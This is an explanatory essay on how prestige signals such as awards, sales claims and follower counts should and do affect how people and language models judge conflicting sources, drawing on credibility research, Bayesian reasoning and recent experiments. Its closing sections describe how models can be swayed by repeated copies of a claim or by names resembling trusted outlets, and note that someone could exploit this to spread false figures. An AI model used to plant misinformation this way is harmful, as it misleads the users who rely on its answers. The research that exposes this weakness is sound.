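# How language models weigh awards, bestseller status and other prestige signals when judging sources

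## Prestige signals and how people and models use them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions by searching the web and writing a reply based on the pages they find. Along with facts, those pages usually contain prestige signals such as awards, sales claims, publishers' names, and follower and citation counts, which the model also reads.

Suppose a user asks a model how much water it takes to grow a kilogram of almonds, and a search returns two pages. One advertises a popular food book and gives the author's estimate under the banner "award-winning #1 bestseller". The other is a plain technical report with a table of orchard measurements and an estimate half as large. The model has to choose one estimate or give both and explain the disagreement, and the banner may influence its choice.

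The banner is a prestige signal, a mark of standing that comes with a source but is separate from its content. It may well raise the book's credibility, which is how believable a source seems to whoever judges it. Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, note that communication researchers and psychologists treat credibility as a perception in the receiver, so two people can judge the same page differently. The banner does not change the book's reliability, which is how often a source's factual claims are correct. Whether the almond figure is correct does not depend on who reads it.

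Whether a claim is true, whether a work is good and whether people buy it are separate questions, and an award or bestseller label can be strong evidence on one but almost none on another. Prize judges may have admired a book's prose, and buyers may have wanted a gift, even if the book contains factual errors. An accurate report may also find few readers. The strength of a prestige signal as evidence of truth depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a correct claim is to carry the signal than an incorrect one.

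### Why people look at the source

People rely on the name on the cover when they judge a claim, because reading the name takes a second and checking the claim might take a week. Almost nobody who reads about almonds, for example, can measure an orchard. Psychologists measured how heavily people rely on such signals as early as 1951, with a design that researchers now use on language models.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale a booklet of four articles. The topics were whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built, whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription, a steel shortage, and the future of cinemas under television. Each article had a "yes" and a "no" version based on essentially the same facts, and the experimenters could attribute either version to a trusted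 or a distrusted source. The sources for the submarine article were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In what looked like an unrelated opinion survey five days before the students received the booklet, 93.7% had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3% for *Pravda*.

The source's name made no real difference to what the students learned, but it made a large difference to their opinions. They answered 3.36 of four factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 3.26 after a distrusted one. The net shift in opinion towards the article's position was 23.0% of cases under the trusted name and 6.6% under the distrusted one. Among students who already agreed with an article, 71.7% found its conclusion justified by the facts when it was attributed to a trusted source, compared with 51.2% when the same text was attributed to a distrusted one.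 The effect on opinion varied by topic. On submarines, the net shift was 36% with the trusted source and zero with the distrusted one, while on cinemas a movie-gossip columnist moved slightly more students than *Fortune* magazine did. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so the figures for single topics are based on a few dozen readings each.

Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, which left the two groups almost level. Hovland and Weiss explained this "sleeper effect" by separating learning from acceptance. In their account, the students had learned *Pravda*'s argument but rejected it because of its source. As the weeks passed, they recalled the argument without the source, so they no longer had that reason to reject it.

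Hovland and Weiss put a name on every article, so they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name raised agreement or *Pravda*'s lowered it (they suspected mostly the second). The same name could appear under opposite conclusions, so it did not help the students tell which conclusion was right. The experiment therefore measured how much a name sways people, but not whether they are right to be swayed. Outside the classroom they often are. A student who believes a medical journal over a picture magazine on the safety of a drug cannot run the trial herself, and the journal earned its reputation through work on that very subject. She would have much less reason to rely on that reputation if she could check the claim herself or if the journal had earned it in another field.

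In 1999 the researchers B. J. Fogg and Hsiang Tseng distinguished presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, from reputed credibility, which comes from what third parties report or endorse. Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* uses a domain name ending in .org as a web example of presumed credibility and a site that won an award from *PC Magazine* as an example of reputed credibility. The almond banner is also an example of reputed credibility. The same scheme includes surface credibility, which a professional-looking design can produce, and earned credibility, which a site gains by giving accurate information over, say, a year.

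Of these, only earned credibility comes directly from a record of being right. The others stand in for such a record and are useful when they correlate with it. A presumption works if most sources of that kind are reliable and outsiders cannot easily join them. The .org domain fits this description poorly because anyone can register a .org address. An endorsement works if the endorser examined what the reader cares about. A computer magazine's award to a site that tests printers is useful to someone buying a printer, but it is little evidence of the quality of the site's advice on back pain.

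By the 2000s the web had given readers far more sources than editors could vet, and researchers began to catalogue the rules of thumb people use to judge them. Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010) identified six in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online*. People favour sources whose names they recognise (the reputation heuristic), believe what others believe or recommend (endorsement), and accept a claim once an independent source agrees with it (consistency). They also credit whatever confirms their existing views, dismiss sites that violate their expectations, such as those with typing errors, and distrust anything that seems to be selling something. These rules can conflict. "Award-winning #1 bestseller" encourages trust through reputation and endorsement, but it is also an advertisement, so a reader alert to persuasive intent would trust the page less.

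Metzger and Flanagin do not attribute such shortcuts only to laziness. People check more carefully when more is at stake, for example before a medical decision, and in a survey of 3,991 American adults, respondents reported using quick rules and deliberate checking together. Growing evidence also suggests that simple rules can work as well as laborious ones. How much a rule deserves trust depends a good deal on how hard its signal is to fake. An online store can more easily put a seal of assurance on its own site than write a thousand customer reviews. One study found that reviews predicted how trustworthy people judged a store to be better than either its seals or its reputation did.

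An average of many opinions loses that advantage when the opinions are not independent. People who see a film's rating before giving their own tend to move towards it, so a popular film can become more popular than its quality warrants. Shoppers also look at the average star rating and overlook how few people contributed to it. A label can even override a reader's response to the text itself. Children aged 11 to 18 found Wikipedia entries more believable than entries from other encyclopaedias, but only when they thought the Wikipedia entries came from a more reputable source, such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

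### Prestige as a guide to whom to copy

People who trust a prize or a bestseller list are following the choices of its judges or buyers. Henrich and Gil-White (2001) offer an evolutionary explanation for why people do this so readily. In *The evolution of prestige*, they argue that natural selection favoured learners who could pick out the most successful people around them and copy them. Learners then began to flatter and help their chosen teachers to stay close to them. Once this was common, newcomers could start by copying whoever received the most attention. Prestige, on this account, is deference that people give freely, unlike dominance, where they defer out of fear.

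Relying on other people's judgment helps because skill is hard to observe. Large game is scattered and luck matters a lot, so a young hunter who watches a few trips may easily pick the wrong man to imitate. The rest of the camp has watched for years. *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust*, a study of Maasai herders in Tanzania, gives the statistical reason for relying on the camp's judgment, which is that averaging over many performances cancels some of the noise in any single one.

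A brief cue about whom others are watching can influence which adult small children copy. In *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) showed 23 three- and four-year-olds a film in which two bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored another. Each adult then demonstrated things such as how to use a toy and which drink to choose. The odds that a child followed a given adult were 2.37 times greater if the bystanders had watched her, though with so few children the plausible range is 1.22 to 4.58. Chudek and colleagues caution that "prestige bias" is a technical term for learning from whoever other learners attend to, and does not refer to titles or medals as such.

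In *Prestige-biased social learning*, a review of the research that followed Henrich and Gil-White, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) separate first-order cues, which belong to the person (a suit, a confident manner, a Harvard degree), from second-order cues, which lie in how others behave towards that person. A professor's title on a book jacket is a first-order cue, and a follower count is a second-order one. The distinction is useful for web pages too. Second-order cues are much harder to fake than first-order cues in a village, but it is less clear that this holds on the internet, where followers are for sale.

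*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, an online quiz experiment by Brand and colleagues, set out to test the idea that copying the most-copied person helps only if earlier copiers had seen who was doing well and the learner cannot see that directly. *Formalising prestige bias*, a later theoretical paper, reports that Brand's participants did use copy counts as a cue when those counts had resulted from real success. The almond book largely fails both conditions. Most of its buyers chose it before reading it, and hardly any had measured water use, so they were copying other people who did not know either. The model can see the measurements directly in the table it has been given.

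People sometimes keep using prestige cues after better information becomes available. In one experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, players designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long others had spent looking at each design. When they could later see the designs' hunting scores as well, they still used the looking times about as much as the scores, although the looking times were unrelated to success. Jiménez and Mesoudi caution that two earlier rounds without scores may have trained players to rely on looking times.

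Evidence on whether prestige tracks competence is also mixed. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a man's reputation as a hunter predicted his aim with a bow, the strength of his pull and his knowledge of animal calls, but not his eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, one study found no link between being an "important" man and knowing medicinal plants, but villagers had mostly named men who held office, so the study may have measured power more than prestige. Jiménez and Mesoudi add that the link weakens when a society changes quickly, because people keep admiring skills that are no longer useful. It also weakens when people admired in one field gain influence in another, such as a film star whose opinion on vaccines finds an audience.

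### How the signals reach a model

A language model learns by predicting text, and people wrote most of the older text it learns from. That text is full of the habits described above: reviewers defer to prizewinners, students cite famous journals, and newspapers repeat what a bestseller claims. Prestige can therefore first enter during training, where its influence is hardest to see because the model may later answer without consulting any page. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) distinguished between training and outside information in a study of how models rate news outlets. In a "closed-book" test, the models rated an outlet from its homepage and what they had learned in training. In a separate set-up, they could look up outside information before rating it.

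In retrieval, software fetches documents, for instance through a web search, and the model reads them before it answers. The pages show prestige signals, such as the banner and the blurbs, next to the facts. A search engine has already ranked the pages, possibly based partly on their popularity. A model has less excuse than a person for relying on shortcuts here, since it can read the report's whole table in moments. But it still can't measure the orchard, so when the pages give no evidence for a claim, it has reason to care where the claim comes from.

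Retrieval also produces knowledge conflicts, in which two texts given to a model state incompatible facts, as the almond pages do. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) list the usual causes in *Whose Facts Win?*: two things that share a name, an outdated document, or false information.

Prestige signals can also appear as labels in the prompt, the text that a user or developer gives the model. For example, someone might paste in a passage and write above it "from a Pulitzer-winning history" or "from a blog". The label may be true, mistaken or made up. Unless the model searches for confirmation, it has only the label to go on, and anyone can type that a book won a Pulitzer. A signal that was useful because it was hard to fake therefore loses most of its value as a label.

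Labels like these are easy to test with a label swap, which keeps the content fixed and changes only the information about its source. For example, one passage might say that an invented bridge opened in 1931, and another that it opened in 1934. A model that sees both without labels might choose each date about half the time. A researcher then labels the 1931 passage "award-winning history" and the 1934 passage "local newsletter", asks again, and repeats the question with the labels exchanged. If the model leans to 1931 with the original labels and to 1934 after the swap, the labels caused the shift, because nothing else changed.

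This method adapts Hovland and Weiss's booklet experiment to language models, with some improvements. To measure source preferences, Schuster and colleagues used fictional people, places and organisations, so that a model could not simply remember the answer. They showed each pair of conflicting facts in both orders, since models can favour an option for its position alone. They also asked every question once with no source attached, which gave them the neutral baseline that the Yale experiment lacked.

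## How much an award or a sales claim should change a belief

Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability from an essay by the British cleric Thomas Bayes, turns the likelihood ratio of an award or a sales claim into a change of belief. The arithmetic is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a version of the rule that amounts to this:

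odds after seeing the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of correct claims that carry the signal divided by the share of wrong claims that do. Doctors calculate it for a diagnostic test by dividing the true positive rate by the false positive rate.

### Two books that disagree

Suppose two local histories give different years for the opening of a town's first hospital, and one of them is right. A reader who knows nothing else gives the first book a 50% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 1. The reader then notices a badge on its cover. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

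| Badge on the first book | Share of books with the correct year that carry it | Share of books with a wrong year that carry it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the first book is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juried prize | 2% | 0.5% | 4 | 80% |
| Vanity award | 10% | 12% | 0.83 | about 45% |
| Sales badge | 5% | 5% | 1 | 50% |

The prize multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. Most paying entrants can win the vanity award, and it is slightly more common on the books that are wrong, so the reader should trust the first book a little less for displaying it. The sales badge may be accurate about sales, but it doesn't help the reader answer the question about the hospital.

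The reader has also learned that the second book has no prize, but this hardly matters, because 99.5% of wrong books and 98% of correct ones have no prize either. The missing prize multiplies the odds that the first book is correct by only 1.015, which raises the probability from 80% to 80.2%. Lacking a rare prize can therefore be almost no evidence against a book, even when winning it would be good evidence for the book.

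How much the prize should change a belief also depends on how likely the reader thought the claim was beforehand. If other histories contradict the first book and the reader gives it only a 10% chance, the prize raises that to 31%. If the chance is already 95%, the prize raises it to just under 99%. The warranted weight of a signal is the change in belief that its likelihood ratio justifies, given what else is known. For this prize, that is 30 percentage points in the earlier example, 21 for the reader who starts at 10% and fewer than 4 for the reader who starts at 95%. A fair test of a model would compare its reaction with those figures rather than with zero.

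### What makes the ratio high or low

Measuring a real likelihood ratio requires checking the facts in sources with the badge and in sources without it. Benjamin Edelman did something close to this for websites in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* (2006). Among more than 500,000 popular sites, he compared those with a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices, with the rest. SiteAdvisor, a service that rated the safety of websites, classed 5.4% of the sealed sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. If sealed sites were a small part of the list, the seal's likelihood ratio was about 0.45, so it would lower an even chance that a site is trustworthy to about 31%.

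Edelman's explanation in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* is that TRUSTe verified little, so the sites that sought its seal were less trustworthy than average. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it passed. Edelman had an interest of his own, which he disclosed, because he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The two sides also measured different things, since TRUSTe examined how a site handled personal information and SiteAdvisor examined its safety.

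A badge therefore has a separate likelihood ratio for each question, and the ratio is likely to be near 1 for anything the judges did not examine. Selectivity also limits how high the ratio can go. Suppose half the books entered for an award contain an error and 90% of entrants win. Even if every losing book contains an error, 80% of the books with errors still win, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.25. An award that only 10% of entrants win has no such ceiling, since all its winners could be accurate. But if a jury picked one book in a hundred for its cover design, its prize would be no evidence of accuracy. For the same reason, we learn little from TRUSTe's 12% failure rate unless we know which applicants failed and why.

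The cost of the signal also matters, though less obviously. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence imagined an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. Weak workers produce 1 and strong workers produce 2, regardless of education. Each unit of education costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker 0.5, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y*, and 1 to everyone else.

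After paying for the education, a weak worker keeps 2 − *y*, which is more than the basic wage of 1 only if *y* is below 1. A strong worker keeps 2 − *y*/2, which is more than 1 as long as *y* is below 2. If the employer requires a *y* between 1 and 2, only strong workers get the education, so employers can identify them perfectly even though it taught them nothing useful. If education costs both groups the same, they make the same choice, and employers can't use education to tell them apart. Even then, everyone may keep paying for a certificate if employers assume that anyone without one is weak.

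An award's entry fee alone can't separate careful books from careless ones, because the fee is the same for both. A strict jury makes winning more expensive for careless books, because they win less often. Suppose entry costs $100 and a prize sticker is worth $5,000 in sales. If careful books win one time in 20 and careless books one time in 200, an entry is worth $250 on average for a careful book and $25 for a careless one, so only the careful book is worth entering. If nearly every entrant wins, both are worth entering. Spence limits his model to people who send signals too rarely to have a reputation for honesty to protect. A publisher that issues hundreds of books has such a reputation, which may keep its claims more honest than the cost of a sticker would.

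Displaying an easily won badge can count against a source. *False modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2020) proves in a mathematical model that when the audience has some information of its own, the weakest of those with good news gain most from boasting about it. Some or all of those with good news may therefore keep quiet if the standard is easy enough or expectations are already high enough. A respected university press gains little from a sticker that almost any paying entrant could have, while an unknown press may gain a good deal. If unknown presses also check facts less carefully, the sticker will be more common on wrong books than on right ones, and its likelihood ratio will be below 1 even if the award is given at random.

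### Two badges from one campaign

Publishers often put several badges on the same book. Suppose a marketing campaign wins a badge for 6% of books with correct claims and 4% of those with wrong ones. A correct book is then 1.5 times as likely to have the badge, so seeing it raises an even chance that the book is correct to 60%. The campaign then gets a second badge for 80% of the books that have the first, whether they are accurate or not. A reader who counts both badges in full multiplies 1.5 by 1.5 and arrives at 69%. But 4.8% of the correct books and 3.2% of the wrong ones now carry both badges, so the ratio is still 1.5 and the chance should stay at 60%.

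The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the general proof, using people's opinions in place of badges. The likelihood ratio for two endorsements together is the ratio for the first, multiplied by this fraction:

P(second endorsement | first endorsement, claim correct) / P(second endorsement | first endorsement, claim wrong)

If the second endorser follows the first equally often whether the claim is right or wrong, the fraction is 1 and the second endorsement adds nothing. Goldman calls such an endorser a "non-discriminating reflector". His extreme case is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, so a thousand disciples provide no more evidence than the guru alone. A second endorser adds something if she could have caught an error that the first one missed. For example, a second jury that sends each book to a fact-checker provides new evidence even if it reads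 only the first jury's shortlist.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady denies that dependent opinions are always worthless and says that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can be informative in at least one way. If a bookshop repeats only the verdicts of prizes that have served it well, its choice to repeat this one is evidence that the prize is reliable. The calculation above treated that reliability as already known. The marketing campaign's second badge provides no such evidence, because the campaign chose it for its availability.

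### When the evidence is on the page

The hospital prize's ratio of 4 could arise in the following way. Suppose 20% of the books with the correct year back it with documents that survive checking, compared with 5% of the books with a wrong year. The jury considers only books with such documents and gives the prize to one in ten of them, which produces the 2% and 0.5% in the table. A reader who sees only the sticker moves from 50% to 80% confidence that the year is correct. A reader who has checked the documents and found them sound is already at 80%. For that reader the sticker has a ratio of 1, because among books with sound documents the prize goes to 10% of those with the correct year and 10% of those with a wrong one.

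Statisticians say that one fact screens off another when knowing the first makes the second uninformative about the question at hand. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) gives the example of a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it is running, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should put it at 90% whatever the time, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Yudkowsky argues that authority works the same way. Truth produces evidence and evidence persuades experts, so a person who has the evidence learns little more from the experts' agreement.

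Yudkowsky says "little" because the reader must be able to follow the argument, and because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. In the comments on his essay, Robin Hanson objected that people rarely present a full technical case, and that the arguments they do present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought that people still defer too much when they can partly evaluate an argument. He made an exception for global warming, where an outsider faces so many observations that checking them is even less promising than choosing whom to trust. A later commenter added that a single flaw can invalidate an argument, and that a partial check may miss it. This last objection seems right. The more a reader has seen and understood of what a jury knew, the less its prize should change the reader's belief.

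### Three hard cases

A prize for a history book's prose separates good stylists from poor ones, because good stylists write good prose more easily, but it may not separate accurate historians from careless ones. Spence notes in a footnote that the cost of a signal can vary with one ability and not another. The prize may have a high likelihood ratio for whether the book is well written and a ratio near 1 for whether it gives the right year for the hospital's opening. The second ratio could be a little above 1 if the jury only sees books from presses that check facts, or a little below 1 if the jury favours tidy stories over accurate ones. Without evidence of either, a reader should not change the odds that the year is correct.

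When a celebrated chemist writes about medieval trade and disagrees with a little-known medievalist, the medievalist's training is probably the better guide, even though he is less famous. Goldman defines expertise in a domain as a large stock of true beliefs about it and the skill to answer new questions in it, and he distinguishes having expertise from having a reputation for it. The chemist's fame is good evidence of expertise only in chemistry. Some of her habits, such as care with sources, may carry over, but an editor may also print speculation by a famous author that would have led them to reject an unknown author's manuscript.

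For an unknown author who publishes full data, the lack of a prize lowers the odds by only 1.5%, as the worked example showed, so a reader's judgment should depend almost entirely on the data. This helps the author if the reader can check the data. To a reader who can't, technical arguments are "just impressive noises", in Yudkowsky's phrase. Publishing the data still counts somewhat in the author's favor, for the reason Spence gives: it exposes mistakes to anyone who can check, and a careless author has more of them. The signal is weaker if nobody is likely to check, because tables are easy to invent.

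### The argument for ignoring prestige altogether

If evidence screens off prestige, a judge might do better to take no notice of prestige at all. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A signal should change a belief only if it adds information about whether the claim is true.
2. The judge can assess the claim's content, meaning its argument, data and sources.
3. Once the judge has assessed the content, prestige adds no information.
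4. Therefore the judge should give prestige no weight.

Goldman accepts the demand for information but denies that every judge can assess the content. He considers a novice who must choose between two experts. Much of what experts say is what he calls "esoteric", meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. The novice also can't tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, especially when the other expert disputes it. A novice who looked only at the content would therefore, in effect, be guessing.

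Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge between experts. One is the debate itself. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, the novice has some evidence that the first knows more, although a quick speaker can give the same impression. The novice can also ask how many other experts agree, provided they did not simply copy one another.

Interests and biases are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the companies may have paid for studies of more promising drugs. Still, if only one in twenty company-funded reports is unfavourable, a favourable one should not change a reader's belief much.

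Credentials are another kind of evidence. Goldman treats them as ratings by "meta-experts", people who assess other experts, and a juried prize is a rating of this kind. He bases a novice's trust in the raters on track records, which he thinks may be the novice's best evidence. For example, hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. If an astronomer makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that she knows something. The novice then has reason to trust the people she trains and, to a lesser degree, the people she vouches for.

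A prize deserves weight if its jury has a record of being right on the kind of question at issue, or if others with such a record vouch for the jury. A vanity award may show only that someone paid for it. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed" because novices can rarely look up the records they need. A juror in a civil trial, for instance, has no opportunity to investigate the expert witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) agrees that novices have little hope of settling disputes between experts by assessing the issue themselves, but its title proposes giving up the problem that Goldman set out to solve.

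The philosopher Neil Levy (2023) argues that knowing the author or the place of publication can make an appropriate, and sometimes decisive, difference to how good an argument seems. A reader who meets a puzzling step in the work of a trusted author may look harder for an interpretation that makes sense of it, and may find one. On this view, the reader cannot fully assess the content before considering the name. The danger is that the reader will be just as patient with a famous author when the step is wrong.

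### Prestige and exclusion

Goldman's defence assumes that the people who hand out credentials choose on merit. Helen De Cruz (2018), in *Prestige Bias*, argues that in academic philosophy they often don't. She says a prestigious doctorate would be a useful sign of quality only if it were reliable and equally good people had equal access to it, and she thinks neither condition is met.

De Cruz examined 1,254 hires to permanent or tenure-track posts between 2012 and 2017, using the Philosophical Gourmet Report's ranking to measure departments' prestige. The top 20 departments hired 97 people. Of these, 88 had doctorates from top-20 departments and only one came from an unranked department, although unranked departments had trained 390 of the 1,254 hires. De Cruz acknowledges that these figures alone cannot rule out a difference in the quality of the candidates. She turns to other fields for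 evidence that prestige matters in its own right. In management, graduates of top departments got better first jobs than equally well-published graduates of lower-ranked departments. A study of sociologists found that the prestige of a doctorate had a large effect on where people were hired but only a small effect on how much they later published. Prestige here looks like a signal with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1, which employers treat as if it were much higher.

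Later success can't easily show that prestige was deserved, because prestige helps to produce it. De Cruz imagines two applicants, Chris and Daryl. Chris gets a research post with sabbaticals and travel money, while Daryl teaches eight courses a year on short contracts. Five years later Chris has the better publication record, and the committee that chose Chris appears to have been right. This is also a problem for Goldman's use of track records, since a record built with unequal resources partly reflects those resources. It matters less for eclipse predictions, because whether an eclipse occurs does not depend on who received a grant.

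Unequal access can leave the ratio unchanged. Suppose the hospital prize were open only to large publishers, which issue half of the accurate books and half of the inaccurate ones. If the jury gave it to 4% of the eligible accurate books and 1% of the eligible inaccurate ones, the shares among all books would still be 2% and 0.5%, and the ratio would still be 4. A winner's sticker would be as good a sign of accuracy as before. The excluded authors would be treated unfairly, and a reader would be wrong to count the missing sticker against them, because they could not have won it. The ratio falls when weak candidates can get in through money or family. De Cruz cites a report that in 2007 about 15% of new students at highly selective American colleges were white teenagers who had not met the colleges' own minimum standards, some admitted as athletes and others through connections.

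Spence's model shows that a reliable signal can be unfair. In one version, men and women have the same abilities and the same costs of education, but the employer has come to expect 1.1 units of education from a productive man and 1.9 from a productive woman. Only productive people meet these standards, so the employer's beliefs are always confirmed and never change. After the cost of education, a productive man keeps 1.45 and an equally productive woman keeps 1.05. This disadvantage can last indefinitely, and the employer need not be prejudiced, so showing that a signal is accurate does not answer De Cruz's complaint about justice.

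De Cruz's opponents dispute the claim that prestige is unreliable. On his blog, Leiter Reports (2016), the philosopher Brian Leiter wrote that the title of an earlier talk by De Cruz might as well have said "excellence" instead of "prestige", though he allowed that a pernicious kind of prestige bias exists. De Cruz rejects equating the two, but she does not claim that prestige and quality are entirely unrelated. She also does not need to deny Goldman's point about novices, because hiring committee members are not novices. They can judge a philosophy paper, but they lack time. City College in New York, for example, once cut 637 applicants to 27 partly by asking who had a doctorate from "a good university".

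The University of Miami received 600 applications, removed the names and sent every writing sample to outside referees, who helped produce a list of 20. The department hired someone with a doctorate from a German university, which one of its members thought might not have happened otherwise. One appointment proves little, but the procedure gave the writing priority over reputation. A language model could read all 600 samples quickly, so lack of time doesn't justify giving weight to a department's name. The better justification is Goldman's, that the model cannot reliably judge what it has read.

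## What models do when sources of unequal standing disagree

Language models tend to side with institutions when two sources disagree and neither offers evidence. If a civil registry and a social media account give different dates of birth for a woman, most models lean towards the registry's date. Schuster and colleagues measured this tendency with thousands of such disagreements, and other researchers have run related experiments with real newspapers, authors of different nationalities and experts of different rank.

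### Invented people and invented sources

Schuster and colleagues took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one fact at a time, such as a date of birth or a building's capacity. This produced 7,440 pairs of descriptions that each differed in a single fact. The researchers changed most numbers by no more than 20%, and one of them checked every altered value by hand. When neither description had a source, the 13 models chose the altered value between 49% and 54% of the time, so the two versions were about equally plausible.

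The people and buildings did not exist, so neither version was true. A model that sided with the registry was therefore neither right nor wrong, and the study shows only a preference.

The four kinds of source were fictional too. Government agencies had names such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspaper names combined common American titles with invented towns, social media accounts had handles such as @GrantedMortal7505, and individuals had ordinary names such as Natalie Kennedy. A model's training data could contain nothing about these particular sources, so a preference for one had to come from what the model had learned about sources of that kind.

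The model saw the two descriptions as tables and answered a question about the disputed fact with A or B. The researchers looked at the probability it gave each letter, first without sources and then with them, and subtracted one from the other:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Here A is the answer in the table from the source of interest. Suppose a model gives the registry's date a probability of 60% without sources, perhaps because that table comes first, and 72% with them. Its preference for the registry is then 12 percentage points. With the tables in the opposite order, the model might give the same date 40% without sources and 58% with them, a preference of 18 points. The average is 15 points. Averaging over all the pairs in both orders gives the model's overall preference for one kind of source over another.

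All 13 models favoured a table with any kind of source over one marked "No source available". In the models' combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second and individuals last, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The combined order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions, replaced the letters with numbers or drew less attention to the sources.

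The models also preferred more popular sources, favouring newspapers with a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over those with 100 to 5,000, and accounts with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To test whether the models were simply favouring larger numbers, Schuster and colleagues presented the circulation figure as an article ID instead, and the preference disappeared.

Most models only slightly favoured a "Prof." or "Dr." over a "Mr." or "Ms.", and the preferences for women over men and for local newspapers over distant ones were similarly small. The weak effect of academic titles seems about right here, since a doctorate does not help anyone know a stranger's date of birth. The preference for popular sources is harder to justify. A large newspaper may employ more people to check facts, but the followers of a social media account usually haven't checked what it posts.

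Neither table contained any evidence, so a careful judge might have declined to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely used it. The most cautious, Qwen2.5 32B, gave it an average probability of 59% without sources and 46% with them, while the largest OLMo-2 model gave it 0.2% in both cases. With the option added, 11 of the 13 models still ranked the sources in the same order as they had without it.

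These results come from a narrow setting. The models chose a letter without writing out any reasoning, and all the material was in English. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which newer models have since overtaken.

### When a less credible source repeats itself

The models' preference for government sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues tested one table from a government agency against social media users in three ways and measured how far each test moved the models from their original preference.

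| What the model saw against the government table | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table with both users' names on it | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

Every model ended up favouring the social media version of the table when that version appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. The models stayed with the government's version when the social media version appeared only once, with two names on it.

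A second user might have found the date independently, but a second copy of the first user's table adds no evidence, just as a second badge from the same marketing campaign adds none. Yet repeating the same user's table moved the models by 30 points, while adding another user's name moved them by only 6. Unlike the preference for government sources, this is an error whatever the correct date is.

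People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A statement seems more accurate to people who have met it before, and this can outweigh their doubts about its source. Someone who wants to spread a false figure through models that search the web may therefore not need a respected name if they can publish the figure often enough. Deleting duplicates would solve the problem in the experiment, but Schuster and colleagues doubt that it would be so simple with real pages. A program that deleted matching claims without checking their sources could also remove evidence that independent witnesses agree.

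The researchers also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original order of sources. Further training of a small model worked much better.

### Real newspapers under each other's names

A test of how models treat the BBC or Fox News has to use their real names. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers with the names of real news outlets, academic journals and online shops. For the news test, ChatGPT wrote two versions of each story, and the researchers put a different outlet's name on each. They then asked each model which version it would publish on the basis of journalistic standards. They paired every outlet with every other, so if the models had judged only the content, each outlet would have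 been chosen about half the time.

Some outlets won far more often than others. For American political news, the outlets' win rates with GPT-4.1 Mini had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Larger models generally had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

The preferences changed with the subject, often sensibly, so they were not simply a preference for famous names. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its contests when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics chain Best Buy won 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

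Models were less consistent with follower counts. When Khan and colleagues replaced the outlets' names with their numbers of followers, some models favoured the larger number and others the smaller. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers on X when asked about the outlets directly, but those with more followers when choosing between stories. All the models Schuster and colleagues tested favoured higher counts, but those experiments compared accounts with fewer than 100 followers to accounts with at least 1,000. Khan's team used the real counts of established news outlets, where even the lower number may look respectable.

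Models were also inconsistent about age. They often treated an outlet described as a certain number of years old differently from one described as established in the corresponding year. Nor did they always recognise an outlet under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the full name, but only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such inconsistencies by using names that resemble a trusted one.

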